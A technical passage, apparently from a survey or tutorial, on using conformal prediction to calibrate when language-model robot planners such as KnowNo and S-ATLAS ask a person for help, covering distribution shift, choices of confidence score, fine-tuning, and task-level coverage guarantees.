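The Introspective Planning columns come from runs in which the language model named the plausible options directly. These runs used no conformal threshold and had no guarantee, so they can't show whether calibration survives a shift. Liang and colleagues also built a conformal version of their planner, but they report its results only on test sets that match the calibration mix. The direct version's high success on new scenes is encouraging for the planner, though it was 4 to 7.5 points lower than on the original mix.

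Another of their tests shows that a steady success rate can hide a change that matters for safety. They extended the kitchen tasks with more hazards, such as plastic trays and ovens. KnowNo with GPT-4 succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time on the general mix and 83 per cent on safety-critical scenes alone, but the share of its prediction sets that included an unsafe option rose from 7 to 64 per cent. Some increase was inevitable, since the safety-critical scenes offer more unsafe options, but the user of such a robot would still often have to spot the dangerous choice in its question.

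### Correct for a shift or allow for one

If the designer knows how the mix of tasks will change, reweighting can correct for it. Take the robot that moves from a site with 10 per cent hard tasks to one with 30 per cent. Each hard calibration case now counts three times (0.3/0.1), and each easy one counts 0.78 times (0.7/0.9). The threshold q becomes the smallest score for which

(weight of calibration cases scoring at most q) / (weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − ε.

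At the old threshold, the weighted coverage is about 81 per cent, matching the success rate we calculated for the new site. The threshold therefore has to rise until the weighted coverage reaches the target. Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier. With 400 cases, 40 of them hard, the weighted sample is about as informative as 277 equally weighted cases.

For camera images, nobody knows the weights in advance. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell calibration images from deployment images and turn its output into weights. This requires images from the new site, but they don't need labels. The weights can't make up for scenes that are missing from the calibration set.

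Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that only the inputs have changed. If a new user says the same words in the same kitchen but means a different drawer, the right answer for that input has changed, and reweighting the inputs can't fix that.

The other approach is to allow for any shift up to a certain size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed prediction sets that keep very nearly the promised coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. They measure distance by an f-divergence. If P₀ is the calibration distribution and P the deployment distribution, it is

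D_f(P, P₀) = ∫ f(dP/dP₀) dP₀,

where dP/dP₀ is how much more likely a scene is in deployment than in calibration, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the two distributions are the same, the distance is zero.

The easiest version to interpret is total variation distance, which uses f(z) = ½|z − 1|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is at most ρ, coverage can fall by at most ρ, so the designer calibrates at a failure level of ε − ρ instead of ε. The formula in Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, then reduces to the rank

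k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε + ρ)⌉.

With 400 scenes and a marginal guarantee of 85 per cent, allowing for ρ = 0.05 moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 361st. The minimum number of scenes needed for a finite threshold rises from 9 at ρ = 0.05 to 99 at ρ = 0.14, and once ρ reaches ε = 0.15, no amount of data is enough. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same correction.

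This protection is conservative because it covers the worst shift of a given size. Raising the share of hard tasks from 10 to 30 per cent produces a total variation distance of 0.2, so the method can't give a finite threshold for an 85 or 90 per cent coverage guarantee, although reweighting handles the same change easily. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that the method of Cauchois and colleagues doesn't distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the right answer for a given input. The paper treats the two separately to get smaller prediction sets.

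Small physical changes can use up much of the allowed failure probability. Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm moving a box and shifted the range of starting positions by one centimetre along each of two axes. They estimated total variation distances of 0.051 and 0.076 for different sets of scores, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of their allowed failure probability of 0.2. In a simpler test with simulated aircraft altitudes, they estimated a distance of 0.142 after increasing the noise. Of the two versions of their most direct method, only the one with the larger threshold reached its 80 per cent target.

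Zhao and colleagues estimated these distances by comparing recordings from both distributions, using 800 runs from each in the robot test. Someone with 800 labelled runs from the deployment site could calibrate on those directly and wouldn't need the distance. Zhao and colleagues used the estimates to validate their method, and say that in practice users can treat the distance as a tuning parameter. Cauchois and colleagues consider estimating the likely shift essential to their method and provide estimators for it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines robust conformal prediction with generative models for safe planning.

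Before deployment, the designer has to choose ρ by judgement. For example, the designer might assume that at most 5 per cent of scenes will be unlike the calibration set and that the rest will follow the calibration distribution. The total variation distance is then at most 0.05. The calibration scenes can't confirm the 5 per cent figure because they come from before the change.

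## Choose a confidence score for the planner's options

Coverage depends only on ranks, so any confidence score preserves coverage as long as the software computes the score the same way in calibration and in use. A poor score makes the robot ask extra questions.

In the extreme case, the software ignores the language model and gives each of KnowNo's five options a random score between 0 and 1. With a coverage target of 85 per cent, the threshold is about 0.85, and each option, right or wrong, stays in the set 85 per cent of the time. The robot meets its target, but is left with exactly one option in only about two scenes in a thousand.

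Even a planner that always ranks the right option first can ask needless questions, because the same threshold applies to every scene. Suppose that in some scenes the right option scores 0.30 and no other option scores above 0.20, while in others the right option scores 0.60 and a wrong one scores 0.35. A threshold low enough to keep the right option in the first kind of scene also keeps the wrong option in the second, so the planner asks for help it doesn't need. A good score therefore has to rank the options correctly within each scene and be comparable between scenes.

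### Token probabilities

KnowNo uses the probabilities that the language model gives to the five option letters as confidence scores. This takes one short call after the model has written the options, and even unlikely options get a score above zero. The main weakness is that the model may give some letters higher probabilities regardless of which options they label.

Ren and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had this fault, favouring D and E over A and B. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo's help rate rose to 0.86 and its average set grew to 2.50 options, from 2.22 with PaLM-2L. Both models are now obsolete, but a designer should test any new model for the same bias.

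Shuffling the options stops the bias from always favouring the same kind of action, but it leaves noise in the scores. Suppose a model without letter bias would give the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.25, but the letter A halves an option's weight and D doubles it. If the plastic bowl is A and the metal bowl is D, their confidences become 0.32 and 0.53. If they swap letters, the confidences become 0.81 and 0.08. The threshold has to allow for the unlucky shuffles, so the robot asks for help more often in all scenes. One remedy is to query the model five times instead of once, with each option under a different letter each time, and average the results.

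Some planners score a fixed list of actions instead of options that a language model has just written. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced HERACLEs, which queries the language model about every action available to the robot, such as going to a location or picking up an object. The right action is on the list as long as the designer included it, but the number of scores grows with the number of skills and objects.

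HERACLEs also reduces how often the robot asks for help, without improving the scores. A separate planner, based on formal logic, keeps track of the order of the subtasks. In one example, the robot has to deliver either a drink or an apple before it delivers a pen. When the language model is unsure how to deliver the drink, the logic planner switches the robot to the apple. The robot asks a person for help only if no other subtask is available.

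With several robots, a list of joint actions soon becomes too long to score. Three robots with ten possible actions each have 1,000 joint actions. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) had the robots choose in turn, each taking account of the earlier choices, so this example would need only 30 scores per round. They also considered having a language model write a few joint options, as KnowNo does for one robot. As the team grew, the model struggled to write valid ones, and plans often ended at the "not listed" option.

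### Access and hidden reasoning

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get its token probabilities. Users of a commercial model can get them only if the provider's interface returns them. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave Google's Bard as a model whose users had almost no chance of getting these numbers, and OpenAI's GPT-4V as one whose users could. The designer therefore has to check the exact version and settings that the robot will use. An interface may also return only the few most likely tokens. If one of the five letters is missing from that list, the software has to assign it a low score, and several missing letters will tie.

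A model that reasons before it answers creates a different problem. The probability of a letter then depends on the reasoning that came before it. If r stands for one possible chain of reasoning, the model's overall probability for option A is

p(A | question) = Σᵣ p(r | question) × p(A | question, r).

A single run gives only the last factor, for the one chain of reasoning the model happened to produce. If that reasoning ends with "so the plastic bowl is correct", the letter for the plastic bowl may get a probability of 0.99, even if another run would have picked the metal bowl.

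Suppose the plastic bowl is right, and the reasoning favours it in 80 per cent of runs and the metal bowl in the other 20. The favoured option always gets a confidence of 0.99 and each of the other four gets 0.0025. If all the calibration scenes are like this, the right option gets only 0.0025 in a fifth of them. To reach 85 per cent coverage, the threshold has to fall to 0.0025, which includes all five options every time, so the robot always asks for help. If the reasoning were right in 95 per cent of runs, the threshold could stay at 0.99 and the robot would never ask. In both cases, the confidences are too extreme for the robot to distinguish doubtful scenes from easy ones and ask only when it needs help.

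Averaging over many runs recovers the missing information. In the 80 per cent example, the long-run averages are about 0.79 for the plastic bowl and 0.20 for the metal one, so a threshold can separate them. But the robot then has to repeat the full reasoning many times, which loses the main advantage of token probabilities.

### Counting repeated answers

If the interface returns only text, the software can send the same question many times and use each answer's share of the responses as its confidence score. Su and colleagues tested this on 2,000 trivia questions, sampling Llama-2-7B 20 times per question, and found that more frequent answers had higher average probabilities.

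Frequencies are noisy estimates of probabilities, though. Su and colleagues calculate that it takes 9,604 samples to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. With 20 samples, the margin of error can reach 22 points. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the noise makes the prediction sets larger.

The worse problem is that the right answer may never appear in the samples. Suppose someone says "Put the Coke in the drawer" and means the middle one, but the model strongly favours the top drawer. Its token probabilities are 0.93 for the top drawer, 0.05 for the middle one and less than 0.01 for each of the other three options. A threshold of 0.04 would keep only the top and middle drawers, and the robot would ask which one. If the software takes 20 samples instead, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the middle drawer never comes up. Its score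 is then zero, the same as for an action the model would never choose. Keeping it would require a threshold of zero, which would also keep every other option on the list.

If the options are only the answers that turned up in the samples, even a threshold of zero leaves out the middle drawer, because it was never sampled. Taking more samples helps, but slowly. It takes 59 samples to bring the chance of missing an answer with probability 0.05 below 5 per cent, and 299 for an answer with probability 0.01.

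This sets a floor on the failure probability that the designer can promise. Suppose the right action never appears in K of the N calibration scenes. Those scenes get an infinite nonconformity score, so a finite threshold has to come from the other N − K. The required rank, ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, can't be higher than N − K, which gives

ε ≥ (K + 1)/(N + 1).

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same formula, but with K on top instead of K + 1. This leaves out the infinite score that the paper's own threshold rule adds for the new case.

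With 400 calibration scenes, a marginal guarantee of 85 per cent allows the right action to be missing from the planner's options in at most 59 scenes. KnowNo's stricter guarantee, with δ = 0.01, lowers this limit to 43 because only 43 scores can lie above the threshold. Dropping the scenes where the right action is missing from the calibration set would appear to remove the limit, but the guarantee would no longer apply to the scenes that the robot meets.

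Ensemble Set, an alternative to KnowNo, had this problem in 2023. It counted the model's choices over 20 prompts, which took 20 times as much computation. Each prompt had different worked examples, so the model saw more of them than it did under KnowNo, and Ensemble Set achieved high success with little help when the allowed failure rate was higher. But in some scenes none of the 20 prompts led to the right letter, and beyond a certain point, asking for more help no longer raised the success rate. Conformal calibration would have given Ensemble Set a valid threshold, but the right letters it missed would still have had a score of zero, like the wrong letters that the model never chose.

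Knowing when the right answer is missing would be useful. A standard estimate of the probability of unseen answers is the share of samples whose answer appears only once. In the drawer example, all 20 samples might be "top drawer". The estimate would then be zero, even though the robot needs a warning in this scene.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, used a small classifier to estimate from the question, before any sampling, whether the right answer would appear among the samples. In question-answering tests, average coverage was 74 per cent for the questions the classifier accepted and 65 per cent overall. A robot could use such a classifier to send requests it rejects straight to a person, although 74 per cent coverage suggests that many failures would still get through.

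### Breaking ties between frequencies

With 20 samples, a frequency can take only 21 values, so many answers have the same score. If the threshold falls on one of these values, all the answers that share it get in. Su and colleagues break the ties by adding two terms to the nonconformity score:

score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S.

F is the answer's frequency. H is the entropy of the sampled answers to that question, which is higher when the answers are more scattered. S is the similarity in meaning between this answer and the most frequent one, measured by comparing vectors that represent the two texts. A separate set of questions determines the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

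On trivia questions with Llama-2-13B, this method gave an average of 2.19 answers at 80 per cent coverage, compared with 2.25 for standard conformal prediction with token probabilities. On WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, it gave smaller sets than token probabilities at 55 per cent coverage (1.60 answers against 2.02) but larger ones at 65 per cent (5.33 against 4.61). Most robots need coverage well above 65 per cent.

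The similarity term also makes less sense for robots than for trivia. Similar answers to a trivia question are often different spellings of the same name. But "put the metal bowl in the microwave" differs by only one word from "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", so the term would raise the confidence in the metal bowl because its wording is close to that of the safe option.

### Stated confidence and a second model

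Among scores that need only text, the one that takes the least computation is a confidence that the model writes out. The software prompts the model for a number from 0 to 100 for each option and calibrates those numbers like any other score. If the model gives most options 80 or 90, many scores will tie. Using only "certain" or "uncertain", as in Binary, an alternative to KnowNo, leaves almost no choice of threshold.

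In the runs of software agents that Lin and colleagues analysed in 2026, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step. These agents were not robots, but a robot's designer should check that stated confidence beats an equally simple baseline before relying on it.

A second model can also score the options that the planner writes. It takes the scene, the instruction and one option at a time, and outputs the probability that the option is right. An open-weight second model gives the team token probabilities even when the planner's provider withholds them. The team has to settle on the second model before calibration, leave it unchanged afterwards, and keep the calibration scenes out of its training data. If the second model is worse at the tasks than the planner, the robot will ask more questions. If both models get the same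 scene description and it leaves out the metal bowl, neither will take the bowl into account.

A team that has a model's weights can also use the model's internal layers to compute the score. *Beyond Surface Statistics* measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each layer, and combines this with the answer's frequency. In question-answering tests with five open-weight models, this gave a better balance between coverage and set size than scores based on the output alone, most clearly when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. The sampling floor still applies because the method draws its candidates from samples.

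| Score | Access needed | Calls to score five options | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the option letters | 1 | Letter bias, and extreme values after reasoning |
| Answer frequency | Text only | 20 or more | Right answers that never appear, and ties |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1 | Weak link with being right |
| Second model | A model that the team can run or query | 1 to 5 | May know less than the planner |

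The best way to choose a confidence score is to test each candidate on a separate set of labelled scenes. The designer sets each score's threshold to give the same coverage and counts how often the robot would ask for help. The designer then picks the score with the fewest requests and sets its final threshold on fresh calibration scenes.

### Train the planner to ask less

All these scores use the planner without changing it. *CoFineLLM* (2025; conference version June 2026) instead trains the language model so that its scores lead to fewer questions. The training uses LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small number of trainable weights.

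Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right action, whatever happens to the prediction set. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for sets that would make the robot ask. For one training example, the loss is

loss = −log p_right + λ × g × max(p_rival − b, 0).

Here p_right is the model's confidence in the right action, p_rival is its highest confidence in any wrong action, and b is the bar, 1 − q. The factor g is close to 1 when p_right is above b and close to 0 when it is below. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the confidences change during training, the software recomputes the bar at regular intervals from a calibration set.

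In KnowNo's bowl example, the plastic bowl scored 0.44, the metal bowl scored 0.41 and the bar was 0.21. The plastic bowl is the right option and is in the set, so g is close to 1, and the penalty before weighting is 0.41 − 0.21 = 0.20. Training therefore lowers the metal bowl's score towards the bar. If the plastic bowl had scored below the bar, g would have been close to 0, and the model would have learned almost entirely from the first term, which raises the right option's score, before learning to lower the metal bowl's.

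The experiments used Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight model from Google, in a simulated grid world. The robot had six actions, such as turning left or picking something up, and missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Training used 4,000 missions, and calibration and testing used 400 each. At a target of 95 per cent, the original model kept all six actions at every step, so the robot always asked for help. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate to 12.7 per cent of steps, and CoFineLLM cut it to 9.7 per cent.

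| Target success | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the penalty added almost nothing at the strictest target. Even with a help rate of 9.7 per cent, half of the missions needed at least one answer from the person on call, because each mission has many steps.

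CoFineLLM's other baseline was ConfTr, an earlier training loss for image classifiers that also penalises large sets. The model learned nothing from it here, and the help rate stayed at 100 per cent. The original model was confidently wrong, which left the ConfTr loss almost flat, so it gave training no direction for adjusting the weights. But ConfTr ran without the term that directly rewards the right answer, and CoFineLLM says this term is what avoids the problem. Adding the same term to ConfTr would have made the comparison fairer.

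The success rates were also higher than expected, since calibration with few ties should give a rate close to the target. At the 85 per cent target, CoFineLLM's planner succeeded in 97 per cent of missions. One possible reason is that a grid often has several good routes, so an action that differs from the labelled one can still be right. Another is that the planner may take its top action when no action meets the threshold. Either way, the low help rates partly reflect an easy setting.

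The fine-tuned planner also did well in a setting it hadn't trained on, a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 missions, using the threshold from the original grid, its help rate was 6 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, and it succeeded in 98.1 per cent of missions, compared with 95.1 per cent. No guarantee covers these results, because the calibration missions came from the original grid.

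## Guarantee the whole task, not each step

KnowNo's basic guarantee covers one decision, but most household tasks take several. Suppose a task has five steps and, at each step, the prediction set contains the right action with probability 95 per cent. By the union bound, the chance that at least one set misses the right action is at most 25 per cent, so the designer can guarantee only 75 per cent coverage for the whole task. To guarantee 95 per cent, the designer has to divide the 5 per cent failure probability equally among the five steps, so each step needs 99 per cent coverage.

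Stricter coverage lowers the confidence an option needs to enter the prediction set, so the robot asks for help more often. It also raises the minimum number of calibration episodes from 19 to 99 for a finite threshold, and from 90 to 459 for a dataset-conditional guarantee with δ = 0.01. KnowNo's usual 400 episodes would be too few to give that dataset-conditional guarantee for even one step.

The 75 per cent figure is the worst case, in which no two misses fall in the same episode. If misses at different steps were independent, all five sets would contain the right action in 77 per cent of episodes (0.95⁵). If the misses always fell in the same episodes, they would do so in 95 per cent.

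Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step task in which one coin toss decides both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. In both cases, a planner that assigns each step 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying those confidences gives the wrong probability of completing the task, 25 per cent.

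Some evidence suggests that real errors cluster. Lin and colleagues tested two language models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Steps tended to succeed or fail together, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of single steps underestimated the chance of a run without errors. When errors cluster, the union bound makes a robot more cautious than it needs to be.

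### Why steps are not separate cases

Four hundred recorded episodes of five steps each provide 400 calibration cases, not 2,000, because the steps within an episode aren't exchangeable. Each action changes what the robot sees next. Once the robot has put an egg on a plate, the next scene has no egg on the table. If it chose the wrong plate, the next scene may be unlike anything in the calibration set. The steps also share one instruction and one user, so a single misunderstanding can affect all five.

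Whole episodes are independent draws from one distribution if the tasks are, however strongly the steps within each episode depend on each other. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on episodes, which requires a single score for each.

### Score an episode by its lowest confidence

Let c₁, …, c_T be the confidences that the planner gives to the correct option at each of the T steps. The nonconformity score of the episode is

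s = 1 − min(c₁, …, c_T).

The designer ranks these scores in the usual way to get q. At every step of a new task, the robot keeps the options with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Here is an invented example with three calibration episodes.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
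| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With ε = 0.25, the rank is 4 × 0.75 = 3, so q is the largest score, 0.60, and the bar is 0.40. In a new task, the robot might give its top option 0.80 at step 1 and act. At step 2, two options might clear the bar, with 0.48 and 0.42, so the robot asks for help. At step 3, one option gets 0.71 and the robot acts. Dividing the failure probability among the three steps instead would require at least 11 calibration episodes.

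The proof that this works for the whole episode is short. A sequence of actions belongs to the episode's prediction set if its lowest confidence is at least 1 − q. The smallest number in a list is at least 1 − q exactly when every number in the list is, so

min(c₁, …, c_T) ≥ 1 − q ⇔ c_t ≥ 1 − q for every step t.

The episode set is therefore the product of the step sets, C₁ × C₂ × … × C_T. The robot can't see later scenes when it starts, but it can build each step's set when it reaches that step and get the same episode set. With probability at least 1 − ε, every step's set contains the right action for that step.

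To show that coverage leads to success, we compare the robot's run with an ideal run in which every action is right. If the person always answers correctly, the two runs are identical until a set omits the right action. The episode counts as a failure from that step, so nothing the robot observes afterwards can add to the failure probability. The whole plan is therefore right with probability at least 1 − ε.

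How much this helps depends on how the misses are distributed. With five equally hard steps and independent misses, a 95 per cent guarantee still requires 98.98 per cent coverage at each step, barely below the 99 per cent from the union bound. The method helps more when misses fall in the same episodes or when one step causes most of them. It also lowers the minimum number of episodes in every case.

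Ren and colleagues also state that the average episode set is as small as possible if the confidences match the true probabilities. That result holds for a single step, but for an episode it would require the lowest confidence to equal the probability of the whole sequence. In episode 1, that probability would be 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.54, while the lowest confidence is 0.70. The success guarantee doesn't depend on this claim.

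### When the guarantee applies

Each calibration episode has to show the scenes that follow correct earlier actions. A log of the robot working on its own is unsuitable if it contains mistakes, because the scenes after a mistake come from a different distribution. Scenes during deployment also come from a different distribution after the person gives a wrong answer or the arm drops an object. The robot may recover, but the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the task.

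The number of steps also matters, because a longer episode is more likely to include a step with low confidence. Ren and colleagues assume a fixed number. Wang and colleagues and *CoFineLLM* let it vary between tasks, if calibration and test tasks come from the same distribution of lengths. Suppose a designer calibrates on five-step tasks for 95 per cent coverage and then gives the robot longer tasks with equally hard steps. If misses are independent, coverage falls to about 90 per cent for ten steps and 81 per cent for twenty. A robot that can retry an action indefinitely needs a limit on the number of steps, and reaching that limit has to count as a failure.

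One hard step can make the robot ask more questions at all the other steps. Suppose the last step of a task is to choose a plate for an unfamiliar food, and the right plate sometimes gets a confidence of only 0.25. At the earlier steps, the right option always gets at least 0.60, but a wrong one often gets 0.30. If calibration sets the confidence threshold at 0.25, those wrong options stay in the prediction sets, and the robot asks about decisions it would have got right.

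The designer can avoid these questions by giving each step a weight w_t, chosen using separate episodes, and taking the largest value of w_t(1 − c_t) as the episode's score. The bar at step t is then 1 − q/w_t. In the plate example, when q is 0.75, a weight of 1 sets the last step's bar at 0.25, and a weight of 1.875 sets the other steps' bars at 0.60. The same proof works because the largest weighted value is at most q exactly when all of them are. Designers can also use weights to make a safety margin grow along a pedestrian's forecast path.

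### Several acceptable actions

Many tasks can be done in more than one order. For example, a robot can pick up three blocks in six different orders. Ren and colleagues treat the correct sequences as a tree, with a branch for each acceptable action. At each step of a calibration episode, the software follows the acceptable action to which the planner assigns the highest confidence. This selects a single path, and the lowest confidence on that path determines the episode's score.

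When the robot acts without asking, it stays on this path. Suppose putting the apple on the blue plate scores 0.45, putting the donut on the green plate scores 0.35, and both are right. If the donut option scores above the threshold, so does the apple option, so the donut option can never be the only one left.

A person's answer can take the robot off the calibration path. If the bar is 0.30, the robot asks, and the person may well say "the donut". That answer is correct, but it leaves the apple on the table, and the calibration path contains no such scene. If the planner does worse on this scene, its confidence in the right action may fall below the bar. Ren and colleagues deal with this by listing the options in order of confidence and asking the person to choose the highest correct one, which is an odd request to make of someone who just wants the donut moved.

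The designer can let the person choose freely among acceptable actions by scoring each episode over every scene the robot could reach through such actions. For each scene, the designer notes the highest confidence given to an acceptable action, then takes the lowest of these values as the episode's score. If that score meets the threshold, each of these scenes has an acceptable action in its set, whichever acceptable actions the person picked earlier. This method requires more labelling and lowers the threshold. With three items in any order, someone has to label up to ten scenes per episode instead of three.

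### Sorting food with a robot arm

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method in 2023 on a UR5, an industrial robot arm, using the toy food described earlier. Each episode began with three of 28 items on a table. The simulated user liked healthy food, such as eggs and most fruit, and wanted it on the blue plate. Disliked items, such as donuts and Skittles, belonged on the green plate. The prompt included only ten of the user's 28 preferences.

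The target was 75 per cent. As in the kitchen test, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set. They had lowered Simple Set's nominal target so that its plan success matched KnowNo's in simulation. They ran 50 trials of each method on the arm.

| Measure | KnowNo | Simple Set | No Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal target | 75% | 58% | none |
| Plan success | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task success | 74% | 72% | 38% |
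| Steps with help | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Episodes with help | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Average set size | 1.72 | 2.04 | none |

KnowNo's plans met the 75 per cent target, and one failed grasp explains why task success was lower than plan success. Over 50 trials, a success rate typically varies by about six points in either direction by chance, so the close match with the target is partly luck. With 400 calibration episodes and δ = 0.01, true coverage should average about 80 per cent.

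The robot asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 46 of the 50 episodes. If each episode had three steps, one per item, that is about 1.7 questions per episode. Many of these questions were probably unavoidable, because the prompt gives the user's preferences for all three items in only about 4 per cent of scenes, so the planner usually has to guess at least one from the others. Some may have been unnecessary, because the robot can ask for help when two correct moves both pass the threshold.

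Asking for help at random might have done almost as well as KnowNo. If No Help's errors are independent over three steps, it gets about 74 per cent of steps right. A perfect helper who answers at a random 58 per cent of steps would raise that to 89 per cent, which means 71 per cent of whole episodes would succeed. Fifty trials are too few to distinguish that from KnowNo's 76 per cent.

Simple Set, which is not calibrated on episodes, asked for help at 87 per cent of steps with its nominal target also at 75 per cent.

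### Teams of robots

Wang and colleagues apply the episode score to S-ATLAS, their planner for teams of robots that choose actions in turn. They treat a mission with N robots and H time steps as one sequence of N × H decisions and compute its score from the lowest confidence among them. Fifteen robots with four time steps make 60 decisions. Guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage for the whole mission with the union bound would require 99.92 per cent coverage for each decision and at least 1,199 calibration missions, compared with 19 for the episode score.

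The main test used 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. Each robot chose from 28 actions, including "remain idle" for robots with nothing left to do. With the now-superseded GPT-3.5, S-ATLAS succeeded in 94.6 per cent of missions at a 90 per cent target and 96.6 per cent at a 95 per cent target. It asked for help with 4.4 per cent of decisions at the lower target and 8.1 per cent at the higher one. With Llama-2-7b, a weaker model, those rates were 25 and 40 per cent.

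A robot that rarely asks for help on any one decision can still ask many questions over a whole mission. At a rate of 8.1 per cent per decision, it would ask the person in charge about five questions in a mission with 60 decisions.

The success rates were also measured under favourable calibration conditions. Wang and colleagues drew 30 new calibration sequences for every test mission, which matches the marginal guarantee. A team that calibrated once on 30 sequences and used the largest score as its threshold could guarantee only about 86 per cent at δ = 0.01.

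S-ATLAS needed less help than a planner that scored joint actions for the whole team. With two robots, Llama-3-8b and a 90 per cent target, S-ATLAS asked for help with about 8 per cent of decisions, while the joint planner, choosing from 784 combinations, asked for help with about 30 per cent. Because S-ATLAS made two decisions per time step, one for each robot, it asked for help in at most about 16 per cent of time steps. It also planned a mission in 4 minutes instead of 24. When a language model wrote four joint options to replace the full set of combinations, at least one was valid in 95 per cent of planning steps for one robot, 48 per cent for three and 20 per cent for ten.

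When a robot has more than one option left, the team can change the order in which the robots choose and try again before asking a person. In one mission, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and the robot that chose first was left with two options, going to the bottle or going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, its only option was going to the fridge. Changing the order once removed the need for help in two of the five missions tested.

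Wang and colleagues argue that these retries preserve the guarantee because the calibration sequences can also use randomly chosen orders. I don't think that is enough, because the team stops once an order leaves each robot with one option, even if that option is wrong. If the first order had left the fridge and the bottle, and the second only the bottle, the team would have discarded the set with the right answer. A safer score would use the lowest confidence over every order the team might try. The main success rates aren't affected, because those tests allowed no retries.

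### Step and task uncertainty in software agents

Software agents that work in stages have the same problem, and *PASC* (2026) solves it much as KnowNo does. It takes the highest nonconformity score over the stages of a language-processing pipeline, calibrates once, and applies the resulting threshold at each stage.

This requires the scores from all stages on the same calibration cases. A robot builder who buys an object detector from one company and a planner from another may have only a log of which component failed when. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies what one can prove from such a log. For two stages, the chance that at least one fails is the sum of their failure probabilities minus the chance that both fail. If each fails 5 per cent of the time and both fail together 2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least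 one fails is 8 per cent, compared with the union bound of 10 per cent.

With three or more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can underestimate the risk. Suppose three stages each fail 5 per cent of the time, always together. Their failure rates add up to 15 per cent, and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so the formula gives a risk of zero when the true risk is 5 per cent. Li instead subtracts only enough overlaps to link the stages in a tree, which never underestimates the risk. Linking three stages takes two overlaps, so the result is 15 − 10 = 5 per cent, which is exact in this example.

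Li tested six open language models on two-stage intrusion detection, in which an agent first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With a 90 per cent target and the failure probability split between the stages, both prediction sets contained the correct answer 92.7 per cent of the time on average. Subtracting a certified overlap tightened the risk bound by only 0.6 per cent on average. Auditing both stages together tightened it by 13.7 per cent when the audit sample was large enough, but with a smaller sample the bound was looser than the plain union bound. Li recommends joint calibration wherever the scores are available.

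An episode guarantee is also fixed before the task starts, so it doesn't give the chance of success partway through. Lin and colleagues propose estimating that chance from the history so far and checking its calibration separately at each stage of a run. The amount of data available for this falls quickly at later stages. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of failure, only about 143 of 400 labelled runs reach step 21 without an error.

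They also point out that not every error ruins a task. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but it can't take back an email to the wrong person. In the sorting task, a robot that puts an egg on the wrong plate can move it to the other. The episode score counts any missed step as a failure of the whole task, so a robot that can undo its mistakes may succeed more often than the guaranteed rate. It may also ask some questions that it could have answered by trying an action.

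## Tell an ambiguous instruction from a planner that does not know

KnowNo's robot asks a person whenever its prediction set holds more than one option. Asking works well if the instruction was ambiguous. It is a nuisance if the planner lacks knowledge that most people have, and it doesn't help if the robot's arm can't do the job.

### Three causes of a large set

Suppose someone says "Put the cup on the table", and the counter has a glass cup and a ceramic one. Both fit the instruction, and only the person knows which one they meant. A better planner would not resolve the ambiguity, so the robot should ask.

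Now suppose the person says "Warm up my soup", and the robot must choose between a melamine bowl and a ceramic one. Melamine shouldn't be microwaved, but the planner doesn't know that, so it rates the bowls about equally. Most people would find it tiresome to be asked which bowl to use. The robot would do better to use a model that knows about melamine, or to turn the bowl over and read the label. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a robot has to fetch a toy car from under a table but can't see the car, so it should move and look for it.

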